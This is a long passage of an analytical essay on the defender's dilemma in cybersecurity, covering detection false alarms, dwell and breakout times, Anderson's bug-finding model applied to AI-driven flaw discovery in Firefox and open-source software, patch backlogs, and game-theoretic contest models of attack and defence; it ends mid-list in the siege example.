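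False alarms are one reason responses come late. Suppose that 1% of the connections to a network are attacks, and that a detector classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of legitimate connections correctly. Out of 100,000 connections, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. UT Austin's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* give the same result from the same percentages. Expecting a 90% accurate detector to be right about 90% of its alarms is the base-rate fallacy, which ignores how rare attacks are.

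Making this detector more sensitive would hardly help, because even if it caught every attack, 91% of its alarms would be false. But if it wrongly flagged only one legitimate connection in 1,000 instead of one in ten, 90% of its alarms would be real. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system.

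The effect on d can be large. Suppose the security team can investigate only one alarm in ten and cannot tell which are real. It looks at 90 of the 1,000 attacks. If it investigates the same share of failed tries at each stage, d is 0.09 rather than 0.9, and the attacker's chance of passing ten stages rises from 0.2% to 42%. The 42% is somewhat too high for a long operation, since an investigation that starts too late to stop the second stage may still stop the ninth.

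*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. The problem may be getting worse as companies put AI agents to work on their own networks. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August 2026, activity by such agents produced about 2.5 times as many leads for CrowdStrike's analysts as manual activity did. The analysts must separate the harmless leads from real intrusions.

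Cutting off an intruder also takes time, even after a correct alarm. An executive at the security company Illumio reported the results of its survey of professionals in TechRadar's *Predictable attacks, unpredictable defenses*. Of those surveyed, 95% were confident that they could detect an intruder moving through their network, but only 17% could isolate an affected system almost immediately, and 51% needed a few hours or longer. Illumio sells tools for isolating systems, and confidence is a poor measure of real detection, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate how slow they were.

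Defenders cannot see an attacker's failures in some parts of a network. Espionage groups deliberately target routers and similar devices, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year's investigations by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant. These devices typically lack the monitoring software that companies run on ordinary computers. Sophos found that missing logs were among the most common problems in its investigations. Some firewalls kept their logs for only seven days by default, and a few for only 24 hours.

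Attackers look for these gaps and can do their trial and error there. If the defender catches half of all failures at each of ten stages, the attacker's chance of success is 1.7%, but it rises to 13% if the defender cannot see five of those stages.

### How long intruders stay and how fast they spread

No public dataset measures d directly, because that would require counting failed tries that nobody noticed. Security companies publish two related figures. Dwell time is how long intruders are in a network before anyone detects them, and breakout time is how long they take to get from the first machine to a second.

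Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The figures come from Mandiant's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, so they leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which makes the median too short as a figure for all intrusions. Companies are also unlikely to hire outside investigators for an intrusion that their own staff stopped within minutes, and leaving out those cases makes the median too long.

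In 52% of Mandiant's cases the organisation noticed the intrusion itself, in 34% an outsider told it, and in 14% the attackers did. The median time to discovery was about nine days when the organisation noticed the intrusion itself and 25 days when an outsider reported it, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

In 44% of ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand payment. The dwell time ends on that day, even though the defender didn't find the attacker. A short dwell time can therefore mean either that the defender was alert or that the attacker finished quickly, so a falling median does not by itself show that defenders are getting better at detecting attacks.

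Sophos reports a median of only three days. Its sample is 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, excluding those with unclear records. Two differences from Mandiant's sample probably explain much of the gap: 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and 69% from customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. The median was two days for the monitored customers and five for those who called in Sophos's incident response team. This fits the idea that monitoring speeds up detection, although companies that pay for monitoring may also be more careful in other ways.

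In the same cases, intruders who stole data typically did so about 79 hours after the attack began, and defenders detected them only 1.87 hours later. The defenders had more than three days before the theft in which a single effective detection could have ended the attempt. Attackers also choose when to strike, since 88% of the ransomware in Sophos' cases was launched outside business hours.

Breakout time is much shorter. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 98 minutes in 2021.

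The selection of cases matters here too. CrowdStrike's *The Myth of Part-Time Threat Hunting, Part 1* explains that the 2020 average for criminals covers hands-on intrusions for which the company could work out a breakout time. Its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) likewise counted only intrusions in which the company had detected movement between machines and could name the type of attacker. If CrowdStrike still does this, the 29-minute figure leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine.

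Better defence can lower such an average. Suppose half of all intruders spread after 20 minutes and the other half after 100, so the average is 60. If defenders learn to evict everyone within an hour, the slow half never spreads, and the average drops to 20 minutes although no intruder has become faster. This may explain some of the fall since 2021. But Sophos found intruders speeding up by a different measure. The median time before they tried to reach Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls a company's accounts and permissions, fell by 70% in a year to 3.4 hours.

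In 2021 CrowdStrike urged security teams to detect an intrusion within one minute, understand it within ten and respond within 60. When breakout time averaged 98 minutes, a team that met all three targets would usually have responded before the intruder spread. Now that it averages 29 minutes, the same team would usually be too late to keep the intruder on one machine, though it might still prevent the theft.

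Mandiant reports an even shorter interval. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and pass their access to another group, which carries out the main attack. The median time between entry and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, as Help Net Security notes, and the second group does not always start work immediately. In one case it became active after about 70 minutes, then destroyed the victim's backups and installed ransomware. Until then, the only sign of trouble was a common piece of malware from a fake browser update, which a busy team might have left for later. Mandiant therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent.

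Together, the figures suggest that d is often low in the intrusions that companies investigate. Intruders need minutes or hours to spread, and defenders commonly need days to notice. The samples are too different to subtract one figure from the other, and they all leave out attempts that defenders stopped early enough to need no investigation.

### What each side learns from a failure

So far p has stayed the same from one try to the next, but the attacker also learns from each failure. Suppose one of ten methods works against a certain target. An attacker who picks a method at random each time needs ten tries on average and has a 35% chance of failing all of the first ten. An attacker who crosses off each method that fails needs 5.5 tries on average and never more than ten. When the firewall blocked the intruder at the law firm, the intruder learned that the next try should use a service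 the firm allowed.

Attackers can also keep what they gained before they failed. Sophos describes a phishing campaign (deceptive messages meant to steal passwords) that targeted one company in three waves. The first wave came from an outside account that used a trusted employee's name. Several people entered their passwords on a fake login page and approved the confirmation request that followed. The attacker sent the second wave from one of the accounts stolen in the first, so the messages came from a colleague's real account.

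The company was slow to reset the stolen accounts. Nearly a week later the attacker sent a third wave from another employee's account. This time the victims saw no confirmation request because the approval from the week before was still valid, so the defence had one stage fewer. Sophos' response team then ended the attack with little damage, but the waves had affected more than a fifth of the employees.

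Each wave in this case made the next one easier, so treating them as three independent attempts would understate the attacker's chances. Resetting the accounts after the first wave would have forced the attacker to start over. Whether an attacker can build on an earlier attempt therefore depends on how thoroughly the defender cleans up after it.

Defenders also learn from failed attempts, which is how Lockheed Martin recognised the third email by its backdoor. Bianco considers this the main disadvantage of getting caught. In his view the exposure is permanent, because once defenders have identified an attacker's tool, server or method, they can share its description and block it everywhere.

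If defenders learn from failed attacks, repeated attempts help the attacker much less than the defender's dilemma implies. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the defender learns enough from each failure to halve the chance of the next. The attacker's total chance of success is then about 19%, even with unlimited attempts. If the chance stayed at 10% per attempt, the total would approach 100% as the attempts continued.

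The evidence that exposure harms attackers this much is mixed. Sophos found that attackers in 2025 mostly used the same tools and techniques as in earlier years, with little or no decline in success. When its investigators could confirm which software flaw an intruder had exploited, the manufacturer had published a warning or a patch a median of 322 days earlier. The victims had not acted on this public information. Attackers can also replace some of what they lose. Kutscher warns that they change their servers so quickly that lists of known addresses and files are no longer enough, and recommends looking for unusual behaviour instead.

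An attacker usually knows when a step has failed, while the defender learns only from the failures somebody notices and records. Mandiant found that intruders using Brickstorm, a backdoor designed for devices that cannot run detection software, had stayed for 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they have usually deleted the record of how the intruder got in, and the same entrance may still be open.

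## Finding one flaw against fixing every flaw

Many intruders get in through software flaws, which make the best case for the defender's dilemma. The attacker needs one flaw that still works, while the defender has to find and fix them all. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used a simple calculation to argue that even a defender with thousands of times the attacker's resources cannot be sure of finding a given flaw first.

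### Anderson's example

Anderson's attacker, Paddy, works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers. His opponent, Brian, has to learn of the bugs in the army's software before Paddy does. Anderson made these assumptions:

- The software, Windows 2000, has 1,000,000 bugs.
- Coming across any particular bug takes a billion hours of testing on average.
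- Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year.
- Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs to find, a tester comes across one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian would find 100,000 in the same time and would have a 10% chance of knowing Paddy's. But the assumptions give lower figures:

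1. Brian's year of testing is 1% of the billion hours that a particular bug takes on average.
2. His chance of finding that bug is 1 − e^(−0.01), where e is about 2.718. This is roughly 1%.
3. He therefore finds about 10,000 of the million bugs.
4. The chance that Paddy's bug is among them is also about 1%.

The published results would require 100 million hours of testing a year, so Anderson seems to have made an error by a factor of ten. Correcting it strengthens his argument. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, yet after a year there is a 99% chance that he hasn't found the one bug Paddy has. Anderson expected Brian to find it after ten years, but with the corrected figures the chance that he has done so by then is only 9.5%, and Paddy will have found nine more.

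Anderson considered three ways the defender's disadvantage might be reduced. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers to find one, but Brian would still know only 1% of them. Second, a single change might remove many bugs at once, for example if a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software) prevented a common type of error. Third, the designers might make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson thought this third option unlikely soon, because it would make work harder for the outside developers whom companies like Microsoft wanted to attract.

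He also pointed out that people who find flaws don't always report them. An American spy agency that finds a flaw in Windows can report it and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Some of the testing that seems to help Brian may therefore never do so.

### Sparse and dense flaws

The argument assumes that flaws are plentiful and that testers find them at random. Flaws are dense if there are so many that fixing the ones the defender finds leaves the attacker almost as many as before, and sparse if the defender can realistically find and fix them all.

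Suppose Windows had only 1,000 bugs, each a thousand times easier to find than in Anderson's example. Paddy would still find about one a year. But Brian's 10 million hours would now be ten times the average time needed to find a given bug, so he would find 99.995% of them, almost certainly including Paddy's. Someone who knew only Paddy's success rate could not tell the two cases apart.

Bugs also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose that 1,000 of Anderson's million bugs are a thousand times easier to find than the rest. Paddy now finds two bugs a year on average, one easy and one hard. Brian finds practically all the easy bugs but still only 1% of the hard ones. He therefore knows about half of what Paddy finds, but Paddy is as likely as before to have a bug that Brian doesn't know. Even when the rediscovery rate is high, meaning that two searchers often find the same flaws, the defender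 isn't protected without also having found most of the hard flaws.

### The 2026 test on Firefox

The Firefox browser is a demanding test of whether flaws run out, because it is large, decades old and heavily examined. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code, which led to 22 security fixes in one release. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not released publicly. In April, Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with that model.

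Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Including flaws from other sources, it fixed 423 in April. The 271 flaws were not 271 ways to take over a computer, because Firefox confines each website to a restricted process and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out. Mozilla also rates flaws by their symptoms, such as certain kinds of crash, and generally does not check whether an attacker could use them.

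Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could finally find them all. It argued that attackers had benefited from a gap between what automated tools could find and what skilled people could. An attacker could spend months of expert work on one flaw, but a defender could not put the same effort in everywhere. In Mozilla's experience the new model could find every kind of flaw that people can, so this gap was closing.

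A finite number of flaws is not enough to support this conclusion, since Anderson's million bugs were finite too. What matters is how much testing the defender can do compared with the time it takes to find each flaw. If AI multiplies the testing of both Paddy and Brian by the same factor, Anderson's assumptions give these results for one year:

| Increase in both sides' testing | Flaws Paddy finds | Share of all flaws Brian finds | Paddy's flaws that Brian does not know |
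|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

At first the increase helps Paddy, because he finds more flaws while Brian still misses most of them. It helps Brian once his testing finds nearly every flaw. Mozilla's optimism and the fear that AI will help attackers can therefore both be justified, at different levels of testing. The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good tools and that Brian fixes every flaw as soon as he finds it, which in the last row means fixing nearly a million in a year.

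Firefox had not reached the last row by the end of 2026. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of the browser's hidden flaws. In November, OpenAI announced that its researchers had found 81 more high-severity flaws with a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that Mozilla had not known about these flaws, even though it had already searched the code with several generations of AI models.

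The 81 high-severity flaws are fewer than the 180 found with Mythos Preview, but this may not mean that flaws are getting scarcer, because the models differed and OpenAI may have searched more or less thoroughly than Mozilla. Counts per release don't reliably show a trend either. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 flaws, of which OpenAI had reported 41, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. By then Mozilla had begun to list each memory-safety flaw found by its own staff separately, instead of grouping many under one number. For this reason, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn against judging security by such counts in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

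The results do show that testers can find all the flaws that one tool finds easily while others remain. A model that stops finding flaws may only have reached its own limit. An attacker with a better model, or one that searches differently, could still find more.

Evidence from other software on the density of flaws is mixed. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). curl is much smaller than a browser, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the much larger Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 of these were previously unknown. This pattern fits Anderson's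 idea that testers can clear a small system but not a huge one.

His idea of one change that removes many flaws also has some support. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's restricted process by variations on one method. Mozilla changed the design so that the method no longer worked, instead of fixing each case. Its logs show that the AI models tried this method many times and failed. Such a change protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, so it is valuable even when flaws are dense.

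There is little evidence on rediscovery because attackers do not publish what they find. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 30 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla already knew about but had underrated, so different searchers sometimes find the same flaws. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's successes. But recognising a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

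VulnCheck, a security vendor, tallied the flaws Anthropic's models had found in other software and counted only two marked as duplicates among roughly 26,000. That seems to support Anderson's view that testers rarely find the same flaw, but the true overlap is probably higher. Fewer than a tenth of the flaws had reached the software's maintainers, who would know of earlier reports, and Anthropic checks for existing fixes before it reports a flaw.

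### How many of the flaws anyone has fixed

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. About 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and many of these are maintained by volunteers.

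The rise in discoveries does not show how much better the new model was at finding flaws. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. It makes little difference to the defender whether the extra testing comes from better models or more money, because someone still has to repair the flaws it finds.

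Critics soon pointed out that less than 1% of the discoveries had led to a fix. The Cloud Security Alliance was among those who gave this figure, and it is correct as a share of everything the model had flagged. But maintainers had not yet heard about most of those flaws, so they could not have fixed them. As a share of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the figure was about 6%, based on the numbers that Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's public dashboard on 22 May. For high and critical flaws it was 14%, or 75 out of 530. The dashboard's latest figures, in Anthropic (2026), are from 2 November:

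| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of those flagged | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes more of Anthropic's models. False alarms do not explain the low share of flaws patched. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flagged flaws by November and confirmed 94% as real. They may have started with the most convincing ones, so the share of real flaws could be lower among the rest.

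In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded.

The November figures show that the 90-day period was not the main reason. That period had ended by late August for every flaw reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 early reports, about 60% of them would still have no known patch. Some reports must have been wrong, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes, but the overload looks real.

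Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number reported but not patched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the same pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear this backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anderson had foreseen this in 2001, when he joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start filtering them out.

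Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the lack of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic keeps the details secret so that attackers cannot use them. It publishes a hash of each reported flaw, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the description. Outsiders cannot yet judge for themselves how serious most of the flaws are.

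### New flaws and the rate of repair

A single large search reduces the number of flaws, but developers keep adding new ones. Suppose they add a flaws to a product each month, and find and fix a fraction r of all the flaws in it. The number of flaws, F, stops changing when additions equal repairs:

a = r × F, so F = a / r

If a product gains 100 new flaws a month and its team repairs 10% of the existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 1,000. Doubling the repair rate cuts that to 500, and so does halving the number of new flaws. If the team instead fixes 900 of the 1,000 in one burst and then returns to repairing 10% a month, the product has about 570 flaws after seven months, and the number keeps rising towards 1,000.

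The 271 fixes in Firefox 150 were a burst of this kind. Some of the bugs Mozilla found in that period were 15 or 20 years old, and they won't need to be fixed again. To reduce the number of new flaws, Mozilla plans to have AI check each code change as developers submit it. But it warns that developers who rely on AI to write code may produce programs too complex for people to understand, in which new flaws could appear faster than anyone finds them.

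The formula assumes that repairs increase with the number of flaws. A small group of volunteers can fix only so many a month, however many it knows about. If reports arrive faster than the group can handle them, the number of open reports keeps growing instead of settling, as happened in the open-source projects between May and November.

### From a patch to a protected user

A patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw. Firefox's source code is public, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the patch changed before most users have installed it. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, describes Mozilla's plan to reduce this risk by publishing fixes for different layers of defence at different times.

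Suppose users take five days to install an update. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in the restricted process and a flaw in the barrier around it on the same day, an attacker has clues to both for five days. If it publishes the fixes two weeks apart, users will have installed the first before the attacker gets clues from the second. Mozilla has also released updates more often since September, which shortens the wait between writing a fix and sending it out.

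Large software producers gain the most from AI searches because they control every step from finding a flaw to sending out the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and its engineers treated the first hundred or so reports like an emergency, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Companies that tried Anthropic's tool for checking their own code used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic thinks these companies were faster than the open-source projects mainly because they did not have to go through volunteers.

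Their customers gain only if they install updates quickly. Suppose a producer publishes ten security fixes a month and a customer takes three months to install each one. The customer's systems then always contain about 30 flaws that attackers can learn about from the published fixes. If AI helps the producer publish 50 fixes a month, that number rises to 150, even though the software itself is getting safer. At that rate, a customer who installs every fix within a week has only about 12. But Sophos found in its investigations that many customers are much slower than that.

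Volunteer maintainers have to handle the extra work without extra staff. Before the recent models, they already received many AI-written reports that sounded plausible but were wrong, and each took far longer to check than to produce. The new reports are usually right, so maintainers have to fix the flaws as well as answer the reports. OpenAI sent proposed patches with the 304 critical flaws it reported during its work on GPT-6 Cyber. This saves maintainers some work, but they still have to check that each patch is correct and doesn't break anything else. When they fall behind, the companies that build on their code stay exposed too. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that a typical business application may depend on hundreds of open-source components, and a company that patches its own code promptly may still have to wait for a volunteer to fix one of them.

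## How each side divides its effort

A defender with three buildings to guard must decide how many guards to put at each. An attacker can guess how the guards are divided and then pick a building. The odds at each site therefore depend on both sides' choices, whereas the earlier calculations treated them as fixed. Economists study such problems as contests, in which each side chooses how much effort to commit while expecting the other to choose well too.

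### Weakest-link and best-shot contests

A side must win everywhere to win a weakest-link contest, but needs only one win in a best-shot contest. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) traces the term "weakest-link" to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who used it in 1983 for an island ringed by dikes, where the sea comes in over the lowest dike however high the others are.

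The defender's dilemma is a weakest-link contest for the defender and a best-shot contest for the attacker. In the attacker's dilemma, the roles are reversed.

To work out what each side should do, economists need a contest success function, a rule that turns the two sides' spending into a chance of winning. A common one gives the defender of a site this chance of holding it:

d^r / (d^r + a^r)

Here d is what the defender spends at the site, a is what the attacker spends there, and r sets how much a lead in spending counts. If r is 1, a defender who spends 30 against 10 holds the site 75% of the time. Economists call this case the lottery rule, because spending works like buying tickets. If r is 2, the same defender holds the site 90% of the time. As r grows without limit, the outcome approaches the auction rule, under which the higher spender always wins, although the loser pays too, unlike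 in an ordinary auction.

*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) illustrates r with the two world wars. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns kept either side from gaining much advantage, which corresponds to a low r. In the Second, aircraft and tanks let armies concentrate their fire quickly, so superior force counted for more.

### Holding three sites against one attacker

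Suppose keeping all three sites is worth 300 to the defender and taking any one of them is worth 100 to the attacker. Both sides know these values and choose their spending at the same time, and the lottery rule applies. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) found an equilibrium of this game, a pair of plans in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Kovenock and colleagues later proved that it is the only one.

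Let D be the value of success to the defender, A its value to the attacker, and n the number of sites. In equilibrium the two sides spend these amounts at each site:

- Defender: A × D^(n+1) / (A + D)^(n+1)
- Attacker: A² × D^n / (A + D)^(n+1)

With three sites, this comes to about 31.6 for the defender and 10.5 for the attacker. The rest follows in four steps:

1. The defender makes three quarters of the spending at each site and so holds each with a probability of 75%.
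2. The chance of holding all three is 0.75³, or 42%.
3. That chance is worth 127 to the defender on average. Defending costs 95, which leaves a gain of 32.
4. The attacker succeeds 58% of the time and spends 32, for an average gain of 26.

The defender outspends the attacker three to one and is the favourite at every site, but still loses more often than not. With the same two prizes, the number of sites changes the result as follows:

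| Sites | Defender's total spending | Attacker's total spending | Chance that the defender holds all | Defender's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 19 | 75% | 169 |
| 2 | 84 | 28 | 56% | 84 |
| 3 | 95 | 32 | 42% | 32 |
| 4 | 95 | 32 | 32% | 0 |

With four sites to protect, defence is barely worth the effort. Clark and Konrad concluded that with enough fronts, the defender gains nothing, even if it has the advantage on each one.

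Protecting only two of the three sites is never worthwhile, because the defender loses the whole prize if the third falls. The defender therefore covers either all the sites or none. It always covers all n sites if its prize, D, is at least (n − 1) times the attacker's prize, A, which is twice A for three sites.

If the attacker's prize rises from 100 to 200, the defender's prize of 300 is no longer large enough for it to defend every time. In the new equilibrium, the defender spends about 29.6 at each site with probability 3/4 and otherwise spends nothing. The chance of holding all three sites falls to 22%, and the defender gains nothing on average.

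The defender must choose at random whether to fight or give up, because if the choice were predictable, one side would always have a better plan. If the defender were certain to give up, the attacker would need almost no effort, and the defender could then hold all three sites with little effort of its own. If the defender were certain to fight, the attacker would put in enough effort to make fighting not worthwhile for the defender.

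An attacker whose cost of effort halves behaves exactly like one whose prize has doubled, because only the ratio of the prize to that cost affects the decision. Cheaper tools for the attacker can therefore lead a defender to give up some of the time, even though neither side has more at stake.

### One strong attack or several weak ones

Under the lottery rule, the attacker in this example puts equal effort into every site, because the first units of effort at a site raise the odds of winning there more than later units do.

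Kovenock and Roberson solved the same game under the auction rule and found a very different plan for the attacker, who now picks at most one site at random and attacks it with a random amount of force. Kovenock and colleagues call this a "guerrilla-warfare" strategy. The defender still has to cover every site and vary the amounts, because an attacker who could predict them would use slightly more force at one site and win.

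Suppose the defender's prize is 600, the attacker's is 100, and there are again three sites. The attacker stays away half the time and otherwise spends a random amount between 0 and 100 at one site. The defender always spends a random amount in the same range at each of the three sites. On average, the defender spends 150 and the attacker spends 25. The attacker wins a quarter of the time.

In Kovenock and colleagues' model, the attacker has no limit on its means but often stays away because the defence leaves it nothing to gain on average. They suggest that this may help to explain why periods of intense terrorism are fairly rare. The usual explanation is that terrorists lack the means to attack more often. Kovenock and colleagues did not test their explanation on records of real attacks.

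A weaker defender gives up more often under the auction rule. With prizes of 300 and 200, the defender gives up half the time instead of a quarter, but still holds all three sites 25% of the time, compared with 22% under the lottery rule. The defender's average gain is zero under both rules.

### Series and parallel systems

Sites also differ in how much effort they take to attack or defend. The American gold reserve at Fort Knox is very hard to attack, whereas the Statue of Liberty stands in the open. Hausken included such differences in his models, which use the engineering terms "series" and "parallel". A series system works only if every component works, and a parallel system works if at least one does.

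Take a waterworks that needs both its pump and its power line, which makes it a series system. It is worth 1,000 to each side, the defender pays 1 per unit of effort and the attacker pays 2. Under the lottery rule, Hausken's equations give these efforts:

| Case | Defender: pump | Defender: power line | Attacker: pump | Attacker: power line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting costs | 148 | 148 | 74 | 74 |
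| Attacking the power line costs twice as much | 178 | 107 | 89 | 27 |
| Defending the power line costs twice as much | 111 | 83 | 56 | 83 |

When the power line becomes more expensive to attack, the attacker moves effort to the pump, which Hausken calls the substitution effect. When the line becomes more expensive to defend, the defender cuts back on both the line and the pump instead of moving effort to the pump, because a well-guarded pump is of little use without power. The chance of keeping the waterworks running then falls from 44% to 33%.

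In a parallel system, the defender can rely on any one component, while the attacker must disable them all. Suppose the waterworks has two pumps, either of which can supply the town, and the starting costs apply to both. Under Clark and Konrad's solution with the roles exchanged, the attacker stays away half the time and, when it does attack, disables both pumps one time in four. Its overall chance of success is therefore 12.5%, compared with 56% when the waterworks needed both its pump and its power line.

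Whether components are in series or in parallel depends on what the attacker wants. A company that keeps two copies of its customer records has a parallel system against someone who wants to destroy them, because one surviving copy is enough. The same two copies form a series system against a thief, who needs only one. Extra backups therefore give a thief more places to try, even though they protect against destruction.

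Hausken's equations do not hold for all costs and prizes. Where they give one side a negative average gain, he concluded that this side gives up and the other wins by spending almost nothing. In a comment on his paper, *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) showed that this cannot be an equilibrium. If the attacker spends almost nothing, the defender can save the whole system by spending slightly more than the attacker.

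If the two sides have equal prizes and equal costs at every component, Hausken's solution can hold only if the values of r for all the components add up to no more than 2, so under the lottery rule it fails for three or more components. Kovenock and Roberson list about 20 later papers that rely on his result to assume that each side should divide its effort evenly. The waterworks figures are within the range where his equations work, so the substitution effect is sound there, but his claim that a series system can be completely secure or completely insecure is unsound.

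Hausken also considered a network with several paths, each protected by several layers, where the attacker must defeat every layer on at least one path. He concluded that with enough layers on each path, the defender does as well as possible no matter how many paths there are. This result depends on the layers failing independently.

### An experiment with four targets

Kovenock and colleagues tested the weakest-link models on 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, an attacker and a defender divided tokens among four targets, which the instructions called boxes to avoid suggesting war. The defender earned 200 for holding all four, and the attacker earned 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Both lost the tokens they spent.

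Half the students played under the lottery rule and half under the auction rule. Everyone played 20 rounds with each of the attacker's prizes, changing roles after ten and facing a randomly chosen opponent each time.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins: predicted | Attacker wins: actual | Attacks on one target or none: predicted | Attacks on one target or none: actual | Defender covers all four: predicted | Defender covers all four: actual |
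|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 0% | 51% | 83% | 84% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 100% | 81% | 63% | 62% |

The theory predicted the winners fairly well. It also predicted that defenders would sometimes abandon all four targets when the attacker's prize was 80. They did so in 12% of rounds under the lottery rule and 30% under the auction rule.

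The main surprise was that attackers under the lottery rule attacked one target or none in more than half the rounds, when they should have attacked all four every time. Kovenock and colleagues think people who need only one success naturally concentrate on one target. If so, the students may have followed the same simple habit under the auction rule without working out the best plan, which makes the close match there weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

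Attacking all four targets did not clearly lower attackers' earnings. After excluding attackers who spent more than twice the predicted amount, the researchers calculated that, with the smaller prize, attacking one target would earn 3.8 tokens on average and attacking all four would earn 6.7. With all attackers included, those averages fell to 2.8 and 3.1, and with the larger prize, attacking one target earned slightly more.

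Both sides also spent too much. Under the lottery rule with the larger prize, defenders should have broken even, but they spent 47% more than predicted and lost 14 tokens a round.

### The game of siege

An attacker may also attack the same target repeatedly, as the IRA threatened to do. *Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) models this as a "game of siege", in which the two sides fight a known number of battles in sequence under the auction rule. The defender must win every battle, and each side learns the result of one before spending on the next.

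The solution starts from the last battle. In a single battle of this kind, the side with more at stake gains the difference between the two stakes on average, and the other side gains nothing. Suppose that there are three battles, that holding out is worth 150 to the defender, and that one victory is worth 50 to the attacker:

1. In the third battle the stakes are 150 and 50. The defender wins 83% of the time and gains 100 on average.
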